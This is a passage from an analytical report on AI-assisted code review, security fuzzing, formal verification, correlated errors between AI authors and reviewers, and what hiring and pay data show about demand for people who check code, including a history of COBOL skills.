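Newman and colleagues ran the largest study of how reviewers experience these tools. They interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and then surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. About 82% had used AI for review themselves. Most thought it had helped, with 78% reporting better reviews and 4% worse, and 68% reporting faster reviews and 11% slower.

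Newman and colleagues found that AI review was not associated with less difficulty in keeping up with the volume of pull requests on any of the four measures they tested. The measures covered whether and how often people used AI for review or saw AI comments on the changes they reviewed. People who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty, but that may be because overloaded reviewers are more likely to try it.

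The answers on quality help explain this. Of the respondents, 54% said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, 35% said that comments were inaccurate that often, and 28% said that feedback was hard or slow to verify that often. People also used AI mainly as a reading aid, with 79% using it to understand a pull request and only 23% letting it post comments automatically. In terms of the formula, they used AI to reduce the time per change and kept reading almost as many changes. The survey therefore doesn't show how many hours a company would save by letting AI approve changes alone.

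The survey suggests that people would still have to review higher-level concerns, such as design and intent. Respondents agreed by 71% to 14% that their reviews had shifted towards these concerns, and by 56% to 15% that they now put more effort into checking whether a change addresses the right problem. AI reviewers are weakest at that check, since the answer may depend on a conversation that nobody recorded.

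In the LeadDev survey, nearly half of respondents said their organisations let agents review their own code, but 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. 74% said a person always or usually verifies what the AI tool flags. So most firms have added AI review on top of human review, which makes the software safer but doesn't save many hours. CodeRabbit sells AI review tools, so it has an interest in showing that review is a bottleneck, but it has no obvious reason to exaggerate how much reviewing people still do.

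### Searching for security flaws

Some security tools use fuzzing, which means running the program on huge numbers of strange inputs until something breaks. AI models can also read the code, guess where a weakness might be and try to exploit it. If an attack works, the flaw is real, and nobody has to trust the model's opinion. A failed search is much weaker evidence that the code is safe, because an attacker may try something the tool didn't.

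After the rewrite, Bun's team ran 11 rounds of AI security review and set up continuous fuzzing of every parser, the parts that interpret incoming text. By July the fuzzer had run the parsers 100 billion times, which led to about 15 pull requests. Claude wrote the fixes and people reviewed them. No human tester could have done this work, which took around seven billion runs per fix. But Sumner doesn't give a detection rate, which would be hard to calculate because nobody knows how many flaws remain.

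This kind of search works best when failure is easy to recognise, as when a program crashes or reads memory it shouldn't. If the online shop's software lets customers turn gift vouchers into cash, nothing crashes, so someone has to know that the shop doesn't allow it. People also have to decide which findings are serious and whether a fix breaks anything else, so faster searching can leave them with a growing backlog.

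### Formal verification

Formal verification could in principle replace more human reading than any other method. Once a person has supplied the specification, an AI can write the program and a proof that the program meets it, and a small program called a proof checker checks each step. If the checker accepts the proof, nobody needs to read the proof or review the code for the properties the proof covers.

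The main obstacle used to be the amount of work needed to write proofs. The team behind seL4, an operating-system kernel with fewer than 10,000 lines of code, finished verifying it in 2009 after about 20 person-years of work, including building the tools. Only a few kinds of software could justify that much work. AI should greatly reduce it, because a model can try many proofs and the checker will reject the bad ones. In November 2024, the Rust Foundation and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, launched a public contest to verify Rust's standard library, the basic code that most Rust programs use. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* describes how the project outgrew handwritten proofs.

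Many programmers already use a limited kind of formal verification without realizing it. Rust's compiler rejects ordinary code unless it can establish that the code avoids errors such as using memory after releasing it. Programmers can mark sections as "unsafe" to do things that the compiler can't verify. In Bun, about 27,000 of the 780,000 lines were in such sections. Someone worried only about memory errors could start with those lines, which would take about 68 hours to read, compared with 1,950 for all the code. They would also need to read some of the surrounding code, since an unsafe section can depend on it, but the escalation share for this one question would still be very low.

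But the compiler couldn't check whether the new program did what the old one did. Bun's released version left some work undone and was still valid Rust. Checking the code against a fuller specification would have caught this, but someone would have had to write down what Bun should do in thousands of situations, and a specification that long can contain mistakes. A specification is much quicker to judge when the requirement is short and stable, as with encryption or a limit on refunds, than when a product's behaviour changes every week.

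### Whether AI checkers miss the same faults as AI authors

Catalini and colleagues warned that AI reviewers may share the blind spots of the AI that wrote the code, which would limit how much a company can gain by adding more AI reviews. Suppose one AI review misses 40% of faults. If each review's misses were independent of the others', two reviews would miss 16% and five would miss about 1%. But if the model can never detect a fifth of the faults, and each review catches any other fault three times out of four, one review still misses 40% (20% + 80% × 25%). Two reviews then miss 25%, and no number of reviews can bring the share below 20%.

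There is good evidence that AI models often make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025, mostly on multiple-choice questions. In one set of results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more similar errors, so better models may not solve the problem by themselves.

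*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on something closer to code review. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work written by a Claude model. A third of the pieces were code, and the rest were tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the same Claude model, each in a fresh session, found 42.7% of the errors. When a different model did one of the two reviews, they found 56.7%, so about a quarter fewer errors were missed. The findings of different models also overlapped less (37–46%) than those of two reviews by the same model (52.2%).

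But two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, did about as well as the mixed pair, with no statistically significant difference. The gain may therefore have come as much from using a better reviewer as from using a different one. Song also had to exclude some sessions that had failed or had doubtful records.

In a second experiment, ability clearly mattered. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two models solve 116 programming problems and then review the solutions without running them. The table shows the share of final programs that passed hidden tests.

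| Author of the program | No review | Claude Opus 4.7 reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude was the better programmer on these problems. When it reviewed GPT-5.5's programs, it repaired 26 of the 33 that had failed and broke five that had worked. GPT-5.5 also improved its own work considerably, but when it reviewed Claude's programs, it repaired three and broke 13. Review by a different model can therefore make code worse, at least if the reviewer can change the program without running tests.

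Claude failed ten problems when it worked alone. Having Claude review its own programs fixed three of the failures, and having GPT-5.5 review them also fixed three. The sample is very small, but it suggests a difficulty for firms that already use the best available model. They can't switch to a stronger AI reviewer, and the faults that remain are the ones AI is worst at finding. Newer models have since replaced those used in both experiments. They should find more faults, but they also write the code that needs checking.

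As a simpler remedy, companies often start by having the same model review its work in a fresh session, as Sumner did. Song's earlier *Cross-Context Review* (2026) found that this worked better than a second review in the original session. But when Song later reanalysed the data, the fresh-session review's advantage over a single review in the original session was too small to distinguish from chance.

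Tests and proofs are more promising because they work differently from a language model. How convincing the code looks doesn't affect whether it passes a test, and a model's misunderstanding of a programming language doesn't affect a proof checker. But tests and proofs can still be wrong if people or models asked for the wrong thing, as when an AI writes the code, the tests and the specification from the same misreading. Having a person write or at least check the specification is a fairly cheap way to prevent this.

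### How much human reviewers miss

Human reviewers also miss many defects, so comparing AI checks with a perfect human reader would be unfair. Steve McConnell's programming handbook *Code Complete* (2004) cites earlier research in which informal code reviews found 20–35% of defects. Formal inspections, in which several people prepare separately and then go through the code in a meeting, found 45–70%, but few teams today review that thoroughly.

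Reviewers do no better at finding security flaws. Edmundson and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and on average they found about a third. More experienced developers weren't reliably better. All these figures come from human-written code, and they can't be compared directly with Song's because the errors and counting methods differ. But they make it plausible that a good AI review already finds as many faults as a quick human one.

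Human reviewers also have shared biases. As its title indicates, *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) found that the author's seniority biases reviewers. Heavy workloads make AI review attractive, but they also make human review worse. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 35% of respondents said that at least half the time their reviews weren't as thorough as they wanted. In the LeadDev survey, 58% said developers who review AI-generated code understand its intent but not every detail, and 11% said these developers mostly check that it runs and passes tests. A company could probably replace this last kind of review with software and lose very little.

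It is still worth paying a person to review a change if they find enough of the faults that automated checks miss. In the earlier example of the online shop, an expert's hour on refund changes prevented $800 of expected losses. If automated checks first catch 57% of the faults, about the share that Song's mixed pair found, that hour is worth about $345, still well above the $120 it costs. The value of an hour spent reviewing a page layout falls from $90 to about $39, so the shop would rely on automated checks for layouts.

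For refunds, the value of an hour of expert review falls to the break-even point of $120 once automated checks catch 85% of the faults. But the faults that machines miss may be harder for people to see. If the expert finds only 30% of them instead of 60%, review reaches break-even when automated checks catch 70%. Automated checks can therefore end human review of a change well before they catch every fault, starting with changes where a mistake costs little.

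## Hiring and pay for people who check code

If human checking is becoming scarce, employers should eventually have to pay more for it. The clearest sign would be pay rising faster in jobs that consist mainly of checking than in other software jobs, while the number of checking jobs holds steady or grows. Higher pay alone could mean that people are leaving the occupation, and higher employment alone could mean that the work has become cheaper, but if both rise together, demand has probably grown.

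Average pay can also go up without anyone getting a raise. Suppose a firm employs ten junior engineers at $100,000 a year and ten senior engineers at $180,000, for an average of $140,000. If five juniors leave and the firm doesn't replace them, the average rises to about $153,000. This matters because many firms have been hiring fewer juniors.

### Official US figures

The latest figures, for May 2025, are in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). The table compares them with the bureau's figures for May 2024. The last column gives the bureau's projected change in the number of jobs from 2025 to 2035.

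| Occupation | Jobs, May 2025 | Change in a year | Median annual pay | Change in median hourly pay | Projected change in jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 92,230 | −16.1% | $100,390 | +1.7% | −7.3% |
| Software developers | 1,687,890 | +2.0% | $135,980 | +2.2% | +10% |
| Software testers and quality assurance analysts | 186,740 | −6.5% | $104,300 | +1.6% | +6% |
| Information security analysts | 190,650 | +6.3% | $129,180 | +3.4% | +21% |
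| All occupations | 155,495,730 | +0.8% | $50,980 | +3.0% | +3% |

Testers, whose job is most clearly devoted to checking, fail both parts of the test, because about 13,000 of their jobs disappeared in a year and their pay rose more slowly than developers' pay. Security analysts pass, since their numbers grew and their pay rose faster than that of the other three groups. But their pay rose only slightly faster than the median for all US workers, and the difference of about one percentage point between their pay growth and developers' could easily be noise.

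This difference between testers and security analysts is roughly what we would expect if software is replacing more routine checking. Much of a tester's job is running a program through planned cases and recording what goes wrong, work that software does well. Security analysts face opponents who keep changing tactics. But companies also hire them because of cyberattacks unrelated to AI-written code.

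The official figures are also too old to show much about coding agents, because they describe a market in which most developers still wrote most of their code. Each estimate combines six rounds of the survey over three years, so the estimate for May 2025 includes answers from as early as November 2022. Successive annual estimates share four of their six rounds, which smooths out sudden changes.

The projections need even more caution. They come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* and *Information Security Analysts*, except for the programmer figure, which is from Wagedex's *Software developers*, a republication of the bureau's data. In the technical note to its *Employment Projections* (2026), the bureau explains that it assumes technology will advance at its historical pace, and that its methods probably won't give reasonable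 results if progress is much faster. That assumption is probably weakest for software.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics has also lowered its growth projections for these jobs. For the decade from 2023, it expected the number of security analysts to grow by 32.7%, developers by 17.9% and testers by 11.8%. For the decade from 2024, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) expected 28.5% for security analysts and 15.8% for developers. Its latest projections are 21% for security analysts, 10% for developers and 6% for testers. The bureau still expects security analyst jobs to grow much faster than the other two, and it has never expected tester jobs to grow faster than developer jobs.

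### Why job titles hide the checkers

Software developers, programmers and security analysts all have jobs that differ from that of the people who approve AI-written code. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, developers' work includes designing software and keeping it working through maintenance and testing. Programmers write, modify and test code, according to the bureau's *Computer Programmers*. Security analysts look for weaknesses in computer systems, but they also install firewalls, watch networks for intruders, help colleagues with security products and plan the company's recovery from a disaster.

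The large fall in programmer jobs may be partly due to changes in job titles. The bureau expects companies to automate repetitive programming, but also to move some of the more skilled work to developers. Total employment of programmers, developers and testers hardly changed, from about 1,964,000 in May 2024 to about 1,967,000 a year later.

When one job combines writing and checking code, average pay can also hide a large change in the value of checking. Suppose a developer spends 10% of their time checking code, and an hour of checking becomes worth 50% more to employers. If the value of the other hours stays the same, the developer's average hour is worth only 5% more. If cheap code makes those other hours worth about 5.6% less, the average doesn't change, and a survey of developers' pay would not detect the increased value of checking.

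Testers' pay relative to developers' also varies by industry. Testers at software publishers have median pay of $101,070, or 61% of what developers there earn. In manufacturing, testers earn $129,930, or 95% of developers' pay. This may be because faults cost more in software that controls machinery or goes into a car, so manufacturers want better testers. The two groups of testers may also differ in experience, location and duties, so the gap is only weak evidence that employers will pay well for checking when mistakes are expensive.

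### Young workers and experienced workers

Payroll records are more recent than the official figures and let researchers separate workers by age. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from ADP, which runs payrolls for US employers. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms they could follow from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by language models, divided the ranking into fifths, and compared employment in each fifth by age.

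Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is about 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. Employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10%.

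Employers opened this gap by hiring fewer young people. Young workers in exposed jobs didn't leave or lose them more often than before. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where, judging by Anthropic's records of Claude conversations, people mostly use AI to do tasks outright. Employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers, in occupations where people mostly use AI to help with their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at replacing textbook knowledge but complements knowledge that comes from practice. Judging whether a change is safe to release depends heavily on knowledge from practice.

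Experienced workers in jobs exposed to AI generally aren't getting larger raises, as they should be if that knowledge had become scarce. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in the growth of base pay by age or exposure. Among people who stayed with the same employer, pay after inflation grew somewhat more slowly in the more exposed jobs. Starting pay for older new hires grew slightly faster in exposed occupations, which could be an early sign of competition for experience.

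Software developers' pay moved in the opposite direction. After ChatGPT's release, pay grew somewhat faster for 22- to 25-year-olds than for older developers, although the gap narrowed towards the end of the data. Firms may have cut back most on lower-paid young engineers, which would raise the average for those who remain, as in the example at the start of this section. Base pay also leaves out bonuses and company shares, which can be a large part of a senior engineer's income, so the data may miss some extra pay for good judgement.

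### Firms that adopted AI

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, compared firms that adopted AI with firms that didn't, using LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements covering about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms from 2015 to 2025. A firm counted as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its operations. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so, making up 3.7% of the firms but about 16% of employment.

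Before 2023, junior employment followed much the same path at firms that adopted AI and firms that did not. It then fell at the adopters relative to the others, by about 9% after six quarters. Hosseini and Lichtinger found a similar result when they compared juniors with seniors at the same firm, which removes any shock that affects both groups equally. Slower hiring explains most of the fall. Tasks that AI can do also became less common in the adopters' advertisements for junior jobs.

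The result for senior staff matters more to the market for checking code. Senior employment had been growing faster at the adopters than at other firms since 2015, and that trend continued after 2022. If the adopters had needed many more experienced people to judge what AI produced, their senior hiring should have sped up. However, the data end in early 2025, before coding agents were doing much of the work. The measure also misses firms whose employees used AI but which never advertised for anyone to introduce it, so the estimated effects are probably too small.

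Junior employment began to fall surprisingly soon after ChatGPT's release. Hosseini and Lichtinger think firms may have stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over later. If so, early hiring figures reflect managers' forecasts as much as the work AI was doing, and junior hiring could recover if AI does less than these firms expected.

Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026), in *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, used a database of nearly all US online job advertisements and defined a junior job as one that asks for three years of experience or less. In the year after ChatGPT's release, advertisements for junior developers fell by 14–15% relative to those for senior developers. The fall was smaller in related technical occupations, and there was none in mechanical engineering.

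Employers also began asking for more experience under the same job titles. The remaining junior advertisements put more emphasis than before on problem solving, communication and attention to detail, but not on specialised AI skills. These qualities are useful in a reviewer, so employers may have started looking for judgement even in new recruits. But the wording is weak evidence of this, because an employer can easily add "attention to detail" to an advertisement. A firm that asks for five years of experience instead of three at the same salary is paying less for a given amount of experience, which is the opposite of a scarcity premium.

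Junior staff also do some of the checking. Hosseini and Lichtinger give debugging as an example of the demanding but routine tasks that junior staff often do. Demand for checking could therefore fall for junior staff and rise for senior staff, and an average for all checkers would hide both changes.

### Other reasons for the fall in junior hiring

When ChatGPT appeared, several other things were making firms reluctant to hire. The US central bank had been raising interest rates since March 2022. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and were cutting back. A US tax change that took effect in 2022 also made developers more expensive to employ, because companies could no longer deduct the full cost of software development in the year they paid for it.

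Interest rates don't seem to explain the gap between age groups. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that employment of young workers fell by 17.9 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates changes this to 17.8. In an earlier reply to critics, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), they argued that higher rates affect employment in general but don't explain well why entry-level hiring fell so disproportionately. Hosseini and Lichtinger also found no sign that juniors at AI-adopting firms respond more strongly to changes in interest rates. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues' sensitivity measure comes from data before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss some of the effect on software firms.

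Over-hiring can explain part of the fall. During the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall reversed the pandemic rise, while the other 17 took relative employment below its level in 2018 and 2019, and most of that fall came after 2022.

The evidence against the tax change as the cause is weaker for software than for the economy as a whole. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the gap remains when they leave out computer occupations or technology firms, so the tax rule can't have caused the whole pattern. But results that leave out software developers don't show why firms hired fewer young ones. Westby and colleagues compared junior developers with senior ones, and the tax rule made both more expensive. The rule could still have contributed,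 because a firm that needs to save money may find it easiest to stop hiring juniors.

Remote work is the most disputed explanation. Cerina, Nobili and Rosso (2026), in *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand*, found that junior job advertisements in exposed occupations started falling behind senior ones in 2021–22, with no break in the trend when ChatGPT came out. The difference disappeared once they adjusted for how suited each occupation was to remote work. Firms may be less willing to hire beginners if nobody is in the office to teach them. In the payroll data, however, adjusting for remote work reduces the gap for young workers only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. The results may differ partly because advertisements record what employers say they want, while payrolls record whom they employ.

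Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation makes more difference, cutting the 17.9 points to 9.1. It's hard to know which figure is better. The adjustment may remove the effects of disrupted schooling during the pandemic, or it may remove part of AI's own effect, because AI is especially good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach.

The ADP figures may also overstate the national gap. Between 2022 and 2024, the most exposed young workers fell behind the least exposed by 13.2 percentage points in the ADP data, but by only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large official household survey. The margin of error on the second figure includes zero. According to the summary of the August revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), estimates adjusted for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how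 the researchers set up the calculation. The headline figures of 13% and 16% in earlier versions of the study came from such estimates.

AI has probably reduced junior hiring in software, but by an uncertain amount. The decline, whatever its causes, doesn't imply that employers are paying more for people who can check code. A firm that hires fewer beginners may be relying more on its experienced staff, or it may need fewer people.

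### Where checking is sold separately

Prices for checking code are easier to see when buyers pay for it separately. Companies hire outside firms to audit their software's security, and AI companies pay experts to grade the code their models write. Some organisations run bug bounties, which reward anyone who reports a real security flaw. The official pay figures leave out the self-employed, so they miss many of the people who do this work.

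HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes for other organisations, reported paying out $81 million in the year to June 2025, 13% more than the year before. The figure comes from a company that sells the service, and it doesn't show that an hour of skilled work earned more. Total payouts can also rise because more organisations offer bounties or because AI helps researchers find more flaws per hour.

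AI can also make a bounty programme too much work to run. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the widely used data-transfer tool curl, ended its programme in January 2026 after a flood of poor reports, many written with AI. Stenberg wrote that more than 15% of reports had previously described a real vulnerability, but that the share fell below 5% in 2025. A drop from 15% to 5% means that maintainers have to read 20 reports to find one real flaw instead of about seven, which triples the human work behind each finding.

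The curl bug bounty paid people who reported flaws, but it paid nothing extra to the maintainers who had to judge all the reports. AI made reports easier to produce, which gave the maintainers more to judge. When the extra work became too much, curl stopped paying for reports. The closure of a bounty programme can therefore mean that human judgement has become scarcer, even though it leaves less money for people who look for flaws.

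Audit fees are a better guide to the value of judgement, because the buyer pays whether or not the auditor finds anything. But fees can fall without auditors earning less. Suppose an audit costs $60,000 and takes 30 working days, so the auditor earns $2,000 a day. If AI cuts the work to 15 days and competition lowers the fee to $45,000, the fee has fallen by 25%, but the auditor earns $3,000 a day before paying for the tools. Whether auditors as a group earn more depends on how many more audits buyers want at the lower price.

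### More reviewing at the same wage

Engineers can spend much more time on review without being paid more, because most earn a salary. When agents take over some of the coding, the employer can use the freed hours for review. Chen and Stratton's 43.4% rise in review labour is a change in how engineers spend their time. It doesn't measure what a firm would pay for an hour of review if it had to buy it separately.

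Employers could get much more review time from existing staff without hiring anyone. If US developers spend 7% of their time on review, the share that developers in Houck's account thought ideal, a 43.4% rise would bring this to about 10%. Across 1.69 million developers, the extra time would equal about 51,000 full-time reviewers, or more than a quarter of the number of US software testers.

Research on earlier forms of AI suggests that this kind of adjustment is common. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) studied US firms from 2010 to 2023, mostly before generative AI. It measured how far AI could do the tasks in each occupation, and whether its effect was spread over many tasks or concentrated in a few. A one-standard-deviation increase in average exposure reduced an occupation's share of a firm's employment by about 14.5% over five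 years. But a similar increase in concentration raised that share by about 7.5%, because workers could move their effort to tasks that AI did less well.

While AI mainly wrote code, it mostly affected one part of developers' work, and they could move to design, review and release. If AI also becomes good at review, developers will have fewer tasks to move to. Firms might then need fewer developers, even after a period when the average developer spent much more time on review.

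Pay for checking code should rise once employers can't get enough checking done by rearranging their own engineers' time. It could rise first for reviewing changes that few people are qualified to judge. Suppose only a fifth of a firm's developers can safely approve changes to its payment system, and they already spend 30% of their week on review. A 43.4% increase in that time would bring it to 43%, leaving them much less time for design work the firm also needs. Suppose too that the other developers have spare time but can't take over the difficult reviews. The firm would then have good reason to offer its best reviewers a bonus to stay, or pay more to attract new ones.

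There is little sign in the pay data so far of a premium for checking code. Security analysts' pay has risen slightly relative to developers', while testers' has fallen. Pay has grown modestly faster for older people starting jobs in AI-exposed occupations, but the gap in base pay between experienced developers and their younger colleagues hasn't widened. For now, employers seem to be getting more review mainly by changing what their engineers do. But the official pay figures stop in May 2025, and even the payroll records leave out bonuses and shares, so the data could easily miss a recent premium for a small group of senior reviewers.

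## What COBOL and Flash show about pay for scarce old skills

Some programming skills became scarce long before AI could write code, and their history helps show how scarcity affects pay. The usual example is COBOL, a language for business records that a US committee designed in 1959. Banks, insurers and governments still use it on mainframes, large computers built to handle huge numbers of transactions. *This Dying Programming Language Powers Global Infrastructure* (Loynds, 2026) gives the familiar account that COBOL handles most cash-machine and card transactions while the engineers who understand it are retiring.

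Few beginners want to replace today's COBOL programmers. In the *Developer Survey 2025* from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 1.4% of respondents wanted to work in COBOL over the next year, compared with 39.3% for Python. Only 28.2% of those who had used COBOL wanted to keep using it. But companies can't easily stop using it. Nordqvist (2026), in *COBOL still runs critical business systems*, explains that decades of business rules and links to other systems surround the code, so replacing the system is harder than replacing the language.

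The available data suggests that COBOL programmers aren't among the best-paid people in software, even though critical systems depend on COBOL, experts are retiring and there are few newcomers. Those conditions therefore don't seem to be enough to produce high pay. The evidence on Adobe Flash, a set of tools for making animated and interactive web pages, is better because economists could follow individual developers' pay and hours after demand for Flash collapsed.

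### Where the familiar COBOL figures come from

Articles about COBOL tend to repeat the same few numbers. Anthropic's *COBOL Modernization with AI* (2026) estimates that COBOL handles 95% of US ATM transactions and that hundreds of billions of lines are in daily use. *Evaluating LLMs on COBOL*, which introduced an early test of how well AI models write the language, gives the same 95% figure and a total of 800 billion lines.

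The 95% figure became popular after Reuters published it in a 2017 graphic about banks' ageing systems. It doesn't seem to be based on any published count of transactions. It's also unclear what such a count would include, since one cash withdrawal passes through many programs, and only one of them may be in COBOL.

The figure of 800 billion lines comes from a 2022 survey commissioned by Micro Focus, which sold COBOL tools. The survey's estimate of 775–850 billion was about three times earlier estimates. Companies are unlikely to have tripled their COBOL in a few years, so most of the difference probably comes from the method. The number of lines is also a poor guide to demand for programmers, because code that nobody needs to change can run for years with little maintenance, while a short tax program may need work after every budget.

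Articles often put the average COBOL programmer's age at 55 or more, but no official statistic exists. In a survey *Computerworld* published in 2012, half of the respondents said their COBOL staff were 45 or older on average, and 22% said 55 or older. If the average stayed at 55 for ten years, employers must have recruited younger people, because the same staff would have aged to 65.

The best-known pay figure, more than $100 an hour, also comes from Reuters' 2017 reporting. The figure is for experienced programmers whom companies call in to repair faults or get new systems working. It may be accurate for that work, but it isn't what a typical COBOL programmer earns.

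### What COBOL programmers earn

Official US statistics would be the best source, but they classify people by occupation, not programming language. The next best is Stack Overflow's survey, which asks developers around the world about their languages and pay. The table uses the medians reported in IT Brew's *Clojure, Erlang, lead the pack in salaries (COBOL leads in dread)* (2022). Clojure and Erlang are also rare languages.

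| Language | Median pay, 2021 survey | Median pay, 2022 survey | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| COBOL | $52,340 | $75,592 | +44% |
| Clojure | about $95,000 | about $107,000 | about +12% |
| Erlang | about $80,000 | about $103,000 | about +29% |
| All developers | – | – | about +23% |

In 2021, COBOL programmers earned slightly less than people who used JavaScript ($54,049) or Python ($59,454), two of the most common languages. Dice's *15 Top-Paying Programming Languages Aren't the Ones You Think* (2021), an article on a technology jobs site, reports those two figures and presents COBOL as an example of a rare skill that can earn sizable pay, but COBOL's median in the same survey doesn't support this.

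COBOL pay rose 44% in the 2022 survey, the largest rise of any language (ITPro, *Salaries for the least popular programming languages surge as much as 44%*). Pay for all developers rose 23%, so COBOL pay rose about 17% relative to theirs (1.44 ÷ 1.23 ≈ 1.17). IT Brew suggests that shortages during the pandemic might explain this. But only 210 respondents reported working with COBOL in 2022, and a change in who answered could produce the same rise. Suppose Americans in such a group earn $110,000 and everyone else earns $40,000. The median is $40,000 if 45% of the group are American and $110,000 if 55% are. Replacing 21 of the 210 respondents with Americans would therefore raise the median by $70,000 without anyone getting a raise.

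The mix of countries could also make COBOL's pay look too low, since companies send a lot of mainframe maintenance to countries with lower salaries. US-only figures avoid this problem. The online education company Coursera gives a US median of $120,000 in total pay for mainframe developers, which is 12% below the official median for software developers and 20% above the one for computer programmers. Many mainframe developers could fall into either group, so it isn't obvious which comparison is fairer. The official figures also measure pay differently, and "mainframe developer" includes people who don't use COBOL.

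Adjusting for age would probably make COBOL pay look worse, because any comparison that ignores age favours the older group. If mainframe developers had ten more years of experience than other developers, and each year normally added 1.5% to pay, they should earn about 16% more. Earning 12% less would then put them about 24% below equally experienced developers. Nobody has published the data needed to do this calculation properly.

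Contract rates need a different adjustment. A contractor who charges $100 an hour and finds 1,200 hours of work a year earns $120,000, but has to pay for insurance, pension and holidays out of it. An employee with the same annual pay gets some of these on top. The contractor is better off only if the work is steady or the rate is well above $100.

In government, a skill can be scarce without being highly paid. In 2016, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported that the Social Security Administration had rehired retired employees to maintain its COBOL systems. Federal pay scales limit what an agency can offer, so it may respond to a shortage by rehiring former staff, taking longer to fill jobs or postponing changes.

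Age can also make a technology cheaper to staff. Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo (2026), in *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change*, used text data on new technologies and found that they need a lot of skill at first but less as they get older, because by then people have typically worked out good methods and written them down. The evidence doesn't support a large premium for COBOL programmers in general, though some veterans surely earn high fees. The highest fees may also pay for knowledge of a particular bank's system, which another COBOL programmer wouldn't have.

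### Two sudden increases in demand

The year-2000 problem was the first big test of COBOL pay. Many old programs stored years as two digits to save memory. In 2000, a program calculating the age of a loan made in 1998 would subtract 98 from 00 and get −98 years. Companies and governments had to find and repair such dates before a fixed deadline, and they brought back many retired programmers to help.

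Much of COBOL's reputation for high pay probably dates from this period. Employers couldn't postpone the work or train enough new people in time. But everyone knew that most of the work would end in January 2000. A programmer who gave up $20,000 in earnings to learn COBOL, and then earned an extra $15,000 a year, would come out ahead if the boom lasted five years but lose money if it lasted one. A short boom therefore mainly rewards people who already have the skill, and gives newcomers little reason to learn it.

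The second increase came in April 2020, when millions of Americans lost their jobs and state unemployment systems struggled with the claims. New Jersey's governor, Phil Murphy, asked for volunteers who knew COBOL. Dice cites this appeal as a sign of dire need, which it may be, but an employer that asks for volunteers isn't offering a scarcity premium. Delayed benefits harmed families and the wider economy, so a quick repair could be worth far more to the public than the state would pay for it.

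COBOL may not have been the main bottleneck. The historian Mar Hicks argued in *Built to Last* (2020) that New Jersey's trouble came from the website where people applied for benefits, which was written in the newer language Java, while the COBOL system behind it kept working. Supply also responded within days, when IBM, which makes most mainframes, and the Open Mainframe Project set up free COBOL training and a forum for programmers willing to help. A beginner could learn some COBOL this way, but would still have needed someone to explain New Jersey's benefit rules.

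### AI conversion of COBOL

The latest shock could permanently reduce demand for COBOL programmers. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Code agent could help companies modernise COBOL in "quarters instead of years". Understanding the old code had always been the most expensive step in modernising it, so companies often preferred to keep paying people to maintain it.

In Anthropic's method, the agent first reads all the code, maps how the parts depend on each other and writes down what each process does. The company's engineers then decide what to convert first. The agent drafts tests that compare the new program's output with the old one's, and the engineers decide whether the tests are sufficient and which cases an expert should check by hand. The agent then translates one component at a time, with old and new code running side by side. GitHub's team followed similar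 steps when it moved its Copilot software to Rust.

IBM's shares fell 13% that day, their largest one-day fall since October 2000, according to Vlastelica (2026), in *IBM Sinks Most Since 2000 as Anthropic Touts COBOL Modernization*. heise online's *AI to help modernize COBOL systems* also linked the fall to the announcement. But the shares were down 27% for February, which means they lost about another 16% on other days, so investors were probably worried about more than COBOL. The fall is also weak evidence about programmers' pay, because IBM sells the machines and software that customers might abandon, while a conversion project may need more COBOL experts than ordinary maintenance does.

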